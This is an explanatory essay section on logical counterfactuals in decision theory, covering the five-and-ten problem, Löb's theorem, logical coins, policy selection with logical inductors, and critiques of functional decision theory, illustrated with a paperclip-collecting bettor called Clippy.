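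## Logical counterfactuals: what would follow from a different policy

Each row in the tables so far gave the result of a different policy. We could fill in the rows because we were looking at the agent from outside, but an updateless agent has to fill them in itself. To use its formula, it needs the utility of what happens in each world under every policy, including those it will not choose.

The agent is a program with no random steps, so it always returns the same output for the same input. If it returns "pay", the statement that it returns "refuse" is false in every possible world, just as 6288 + 1048 = 7337 is. A logical counterfactual is a statement about what would follow if a fixed computation had given a different output, and the agent needs one for every policy it rejects.

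### Why the usual methods fall short

One method is to use probabilities conditional on each policy. But an ideal probability distribution assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent that knows its own source code is certain which policy it will return. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that the conditional probability for any other policy is then 0/0.

Some philosophers hold that a conditional probability can be defined even when its condition has probability 0. But they then have to get its value from something other than the ratio P(A and B)/P(B), and it is hard to see what that could be when the condition B is impossible.

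An agent that is slightly unsure of its own output avoids dividing zero by zero, but it may get a misleading number instead. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Given that it takes this action, it has probably been damaged and should pay to have itself reset. The agent needs to know what the action would lead to, but the conditional probability reflects what might cause the agent to take it.

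Causal intervention avoids this mistake by changing only the physical act and its effects, but a causal theorist then imagines that the agent's program and an exact copy of it return different results for the same input.

We could instead change the program's output, as timeless and functional decision theorists do, but this requires a diagram of everything that depends on it. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognize its own algorithm if someone had written it in another programming language or disguised it. The diagram should also include an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite.

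Their second approach, which needs no diagram, treats the world as a program too, and searches for proofs of what that program would return if the agent chose a given policy. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and returns the first policy that provably leads to one of them. For example, suppose a blackmailer threatens the agent only if he can deduce that it will pay. There is a proof that refusing leads to no loss, so the agent refuses.

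### The five-and-ten problem

Agents that search for proofs can go wrong even when the choice is trivial and nobody is predicting them. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a program called A can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The universe, U, is a program that pays A whatever it takes. A knows the code of both programs and spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of this form:

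If A takes 5, U pays x, and if A takes 10, U pays y.

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. A takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it takes the $5, although you would expect it to take the $10.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. If a sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. An article in Inference explains why this is surprising. If the theory's axioms are sound, everything it proves is true, so "if S is provable, then S is true" holds for every S. Yet the theory can prove this statement only when it can also prove S.

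Let S be the sentence "If A takes 5, U pays 5, and if A takes 10, U pays 0." The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. A will find it, given enough time, and will take the $5 because 5 is greater than 0.
2. U then pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. A does not take the $10. In logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. A can prove this, because the first three steps depend only on the code of A and U.
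5. By Löb's theorem, A can therefore prove S.
6. A finds the proof and takes the $5.

Everything A has proved is true. But "If A takes 10, U pays 0" is true only because A doesn't take the $10, and A doesn't take it because it has proved this sentence. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake, and A never sees what the $10 would have paid. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* explains more simply that A in effect follows the rule "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5", and a proof that you will do something is not a good reason to do it.

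People don't have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may find it absurd to imagine taking the $5, but she still takes the $10.

### Proposed repairs

A takes the $10 only by default, which may make the example seem unfair. We could instead have A look for any proof of what the two actions pay, starting with the shortest, and then take the action that pays more. In this simple universe, A would take the $10 because the correct proof is very short. But if we rewrite U so that it does the same thing in a more complicated way, the correct proof gets longer and the spurious proof barely changes in length, so A finds the spurious proof first.

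The problem can remain even if, as some suggest, a real agent can never be quite certain about its hardware or its situation. If A is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the same argument can apply within that 95%. Uncertainty also doesn't make the agent's expectations sensible. It might always take the left-hand path because it expects to go right only if it malfunctions, and expects a malfunction to have other bad consequences.

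A comment in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* describes a more direct approach, the chicken rule, under which the agent takes the $10 if it ever proves that it will take the $5. If its axioms are consistent, it can never find such a proof, so it can't dismiss the $10 by first proving that it won't take it.

Soares and Fallenstein's procedure has a similar safeguard. If it could prove that it would not return some policy, it could also prove that this policy led to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false statement. It would then return the policy, which is a contradiction. But this safeguard works only when the procedure evaluates itself. Suppose High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1, and we use the procedure to find the best policy for a simple program that always returns Low. It may pick Medium, because "if this program returned Medium, it would get 3" is vacuously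 true.

An agent can also be wrong about the consequences of an action even when it can't prove that it will reject that action. Garrabrant had conjectured, roughly, that we could trust a consequence if it had a short proof from the supposition and any disproof of the supposition was much longer. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe that pays 5 unless the agent takes action 1. Action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it isn't.

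Suppose the agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that this pays 10. If it did take action 1, Peano arithmetic would prove that the universe pays 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So there is a short proof that action 1 would pay 0, and there is no refutation of "the agent takes action 1" within Peano arithmetic. Yet mathematicians believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and if it is, we would naturally say that action 1 would have paid 10.

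An agent could learn from experience instead of relying on proofs, by occasionally taking each action at moments it can't predict. An agent that sometimes takes the $10 this way will find out what it pays. But an action can have different results when the agent takes it unpredictably than when it does so as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. A single random theft may go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or regards it as an anomaly, but the interviewer would not hire her if she had a policy of stealing.

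*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* suggests that the agent reason about an imaginary agent that makes the other choice, so that a proof about the imaginary agent tells it nothing about its own choice. Its author wasn't sure whether the idea had a subtle flaw. It clearly has one when there is a predictor, as Yudkowsky and Soares found with a similar idea. The predictor examined the real agent, so we have to imagine that she would have made the prediction that fits the imaginary agent. That requires knowing what she would have predicted if the real agent's program had returned something else, which is the original question.

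### A coin toss replaced by a digit of pi

In the original counterfactual mugging, the coin could have landed heads. Suppose Omega instead uses the trillionth decimal digit of pi, which decision theorists call a logical coin, and counts an even digit as heads. Omega tells you that the digit is odd and asks for the $100. If the digit is odd, there is no possible world in which it is even.

An agent that hadn't calculated the digit at the start might have given "even" a probability of 1/2, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 to it, as before. An agent that already knew the digit gave "even" a probability of 0, so the same policy is worth −$100 to it. The two agents can agree on every physical fact and still choose differently, because one started out knowing more mathematics.

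An ideal prior gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an agent with such a prior never pays when the coin is logical. An agent can pay after calculating the digit only if it chooses its policy as though it hadn't done the calculation. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical updatelessness and list it as an open problem.

It isn't clear how much mathematics the agent should pretend not to know. Suppose Omega had used the first decimal digit of pi, which is 1. Few people would pay on the grounds that this digit might have been even, and an agent that took that seriously would have to doubt a lot of simple arithmetic. With the trillionth digit, too, paying is the better policy only if the prior probability that the digit is even exceeds 1/101. If an agent's confidence that the digit is odd rises from 50% to 100% as it calculates, it should pay if it uses its initial beliefs and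 refuse if it uses its final ones.

### Choosing a policy at an early stage

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes taking the agent's beliefs from an early stage of a logical inductor. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities the longer it runs. It works like a market in which the traders are programs with limited running time. They buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a statement is true, and the prices serve as probabilities. The inductor sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For instance, if contracts that a given digit of pi is even always cost 40 cents, a trader could profit by buying them all. The price should settle near 50 cents for digits that nobody has had time to calculate.

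The agent first runs the inductor for a short time and uses the early prices to estimate the value of each policy. A policy is a program that takes the prices from a much later stage and returns an action. The agent chooses the policy with the highest estimated value, runs the inductor to the later stage, and takes the action the policy returns. It can therefore use everything it works out in between, but only in the way that looked best at the early stage.

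With the logical coin, the early price of "even" is about 50 cents, so the agent chooses a policy of paying even if later prices show that the digit is odd. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent occasionally tries other policies, so it learns the payoff from taking the $10 and eventually takes it.

The method also works in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Such an agent can calculate the prediction and may then see no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. But if the predictor has enough computing power to follow the early stage, her prediction depends on the policy the agent chooses there, so the agent chooses to take one box.

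The post also describes a problem that the method probably doesn't solve. A troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as one of its random experiments. Crossing deliberately is safe. But the agent eventually concludes, by an argument that uses Löb's theorem, that it should not cross, and from then on it crosses only as an experiment. Choosing the policy at an earlier stage only postpones this, because the early stage also gets longer over time. The post presents this argument as a sketch that its author had not checked in detail.

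The post's main objection is that the whole method is "a dirty trick". An agent that stops too early may adopt a foolish policy because market prices are still chaotic, while one that stops too late refuses to pay because prices already reflect the digit. Stopping earlier lets the agent pay when the logical coin is easier to work out, but it takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies in general. The post gives no principle for choosing the stage. One comment suggests using a still earlier stage to decide how to use the early one, but someone would have to choose that stage too.

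The author also doubts that there is one correct set of logical counterfactuals to discover. A decision problem looks different at each level of computing power, and some of these views are more useful than others without being more correct. If that is right, choosing a stage is rather like choosing a prior.

### Supposing something impossible

Some philosophers think the supposition itself is the problem. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that mathematicians do reason from impossible suppositions. For example, they prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction. But they accept everything that follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. By this reasoning, if functional decision theory recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the closed box would be empty and would also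 contain a million dollars.

Schwarz argues that if we limit what follows from the supposition, the agent would be certain of the axioms of arithmetic and also of something they refute, so its beliefs would no longer form an ordinary probability distribution. In reply to a similar point by MacAskill, one commenter noted that a logical inductor behaves much like a probability distribution without being certain of everything its beliefs imply. But the commenter admitted that inductors have so far produced only something closer to evidential conditional probabilities.

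Schwarz also asks what else we should hold fixed when we suppose that functional decision theory gives a different answer to one problem. Would its answers to other problems stay the same, and would everyone else who followed it have acted differently too? In his example, you are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. You believe that your father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended against having children, you might never have existed, so according to Schwarz it recommends having them. A reader objected that your father's choice must have been different, or he would have decided against having children. Schwarz answered that you only need some reason to believe it was the same.

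He suggests an easier supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is at least possible. This avoids the contradictions, but the agent still has to decide what else would be different if it were that kind of agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They argue that a functional decision theorist doesn't need a theory of every impossible supposition, because she only has to know how a predictor's forecast would change if her own algorithm had a different output. That is a much smaller task, but she first has to know which forecasts depend on her algorithm.

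### When do two machines run the same computation?

Levinstein and Soares write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that functional decision theory relies on subjunctive dependence, the logical link between machines that implement the same mathematical function.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about whether two machines implement the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours, except that it shows a minus sign only when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing in both places, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign. If the sign has the opposite meaning there, the two calculators compute the same function. The foreign calculator is physically the same under either interpretation. MacAskill argues that whether a predictor has run your algorithm likewise depends on how we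 interpret her machine, so functional decision theory doesn't determine whether you should take one box or two.

One commenter replied that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning we can translate each one's outputs into the other's without losing anything. If you output "one-box" and your simulation outputs "une boîte", all that matters for Newcomb's problem is that the two outputs translate into each other. Differences in weight and power consumption between you and the simulation are also irrelevant.

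This deals with the calculators, but not with MacAskill's further point that a physical process may match many different computations if we allow enough translations. Some part of the US economy might happen to match your algorithm, and then imagining a different choice would require imagining a different economy too. Another commenter, who defended functional decision theory at length, agreed that a successful account must avoid this result and called it one of the main obstacles.

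The same commenter argued that other theories have similar trouble, since probabilities are also partly subjective and causal theorists need some way to arrive at their diagrams. A robot that plays against an exact copy of itself many times may learn more easily that it controls both players than that they are causally independent. But the commenter conceded that extra indeterminacy still makes a theory worse.

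MacAskill also notes that a predictor needn't run anything like your algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, she could predict your choice from your nationality. A functional decision theorist would then take both boxes, which MacAskill thinks defeats the purpose of the theory. Several commenters were happy with this result. Your choice doesn't change your nationality, so the prediction would be the same whatever you did.

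MacAskill imagines a series of cases in which a simple physical process gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny change would switch the theory's advice from two boxes to one. Commenters replied that a small change can switch the choice whenever someone picks the best option. For example, if the price of one hotel slowly rises, at some point you prefer another. I think this reply works if the agent can treat dependence as a matter of degree, but not if two processes must either run the same algorithm or be unrelated.

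### What Clippy needs to know

Clippy can ignore all of this as long as independent coins settle his bets. If he answered B2 differently, the coins would land the same way and only his own payoff would change, so causal intervention gives the right value for every policy. (He could still make the five-and-ten mistake if he chose by searching for proofs about his own program, but then he could make it in any choice, however simple.)

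The same is true if the bookmaker settles B1 by a digit of pi that the bettor can't calculate in time. The bettor needs a probability for an unproved statement, but he doesn't need to know what would follow if his own program returned something else. With the unlimited computing power that kilobug gave him, he would know the digit at once, so B1 would not be unresolved.

Clippy needs a logical counterfactual when a bookmaker's payments depend on a prediction of what he will do. In the earlier example, he got 15 extra paperclips after a win if the bookmaker had predicted that he would give up 1 after a loss. We assumed that she predicts equally well whichever policy he has, so we knew what she would predict under each policy and could calculate the values from the rules of the game. If nobody tells Clippy how her prediction depends on his policy, he has to work it out himself.

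Suppose she might either run his program or simply assume that every paperclip collector pays:

| How she predicts | Expected utility of paying | Expected utility of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| She runs Clippy's program | 4.87 | 4.50 |
| She assumes that every collector pays | 4.87 | 5.00 |

If she runs his program, he should adopt the policy of paying. If she assumes that everyone pays, he gets the 15 paperclips after a win whatever his policy, so he should refuse to pay.

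Clippy may not know which method she uses. If s is the probability that she runs his program, refusing is worth 5 − 0.5s, so paying is better when s is greater than about 0.27. If he knows that s is well above or below this figure, he can choose well without a complete theory of logical counterfactuals. But if her program only roughly imitates his, he has to estimate what it would have predicted if his program had returned a different policy, and there is no agreed way to do that.
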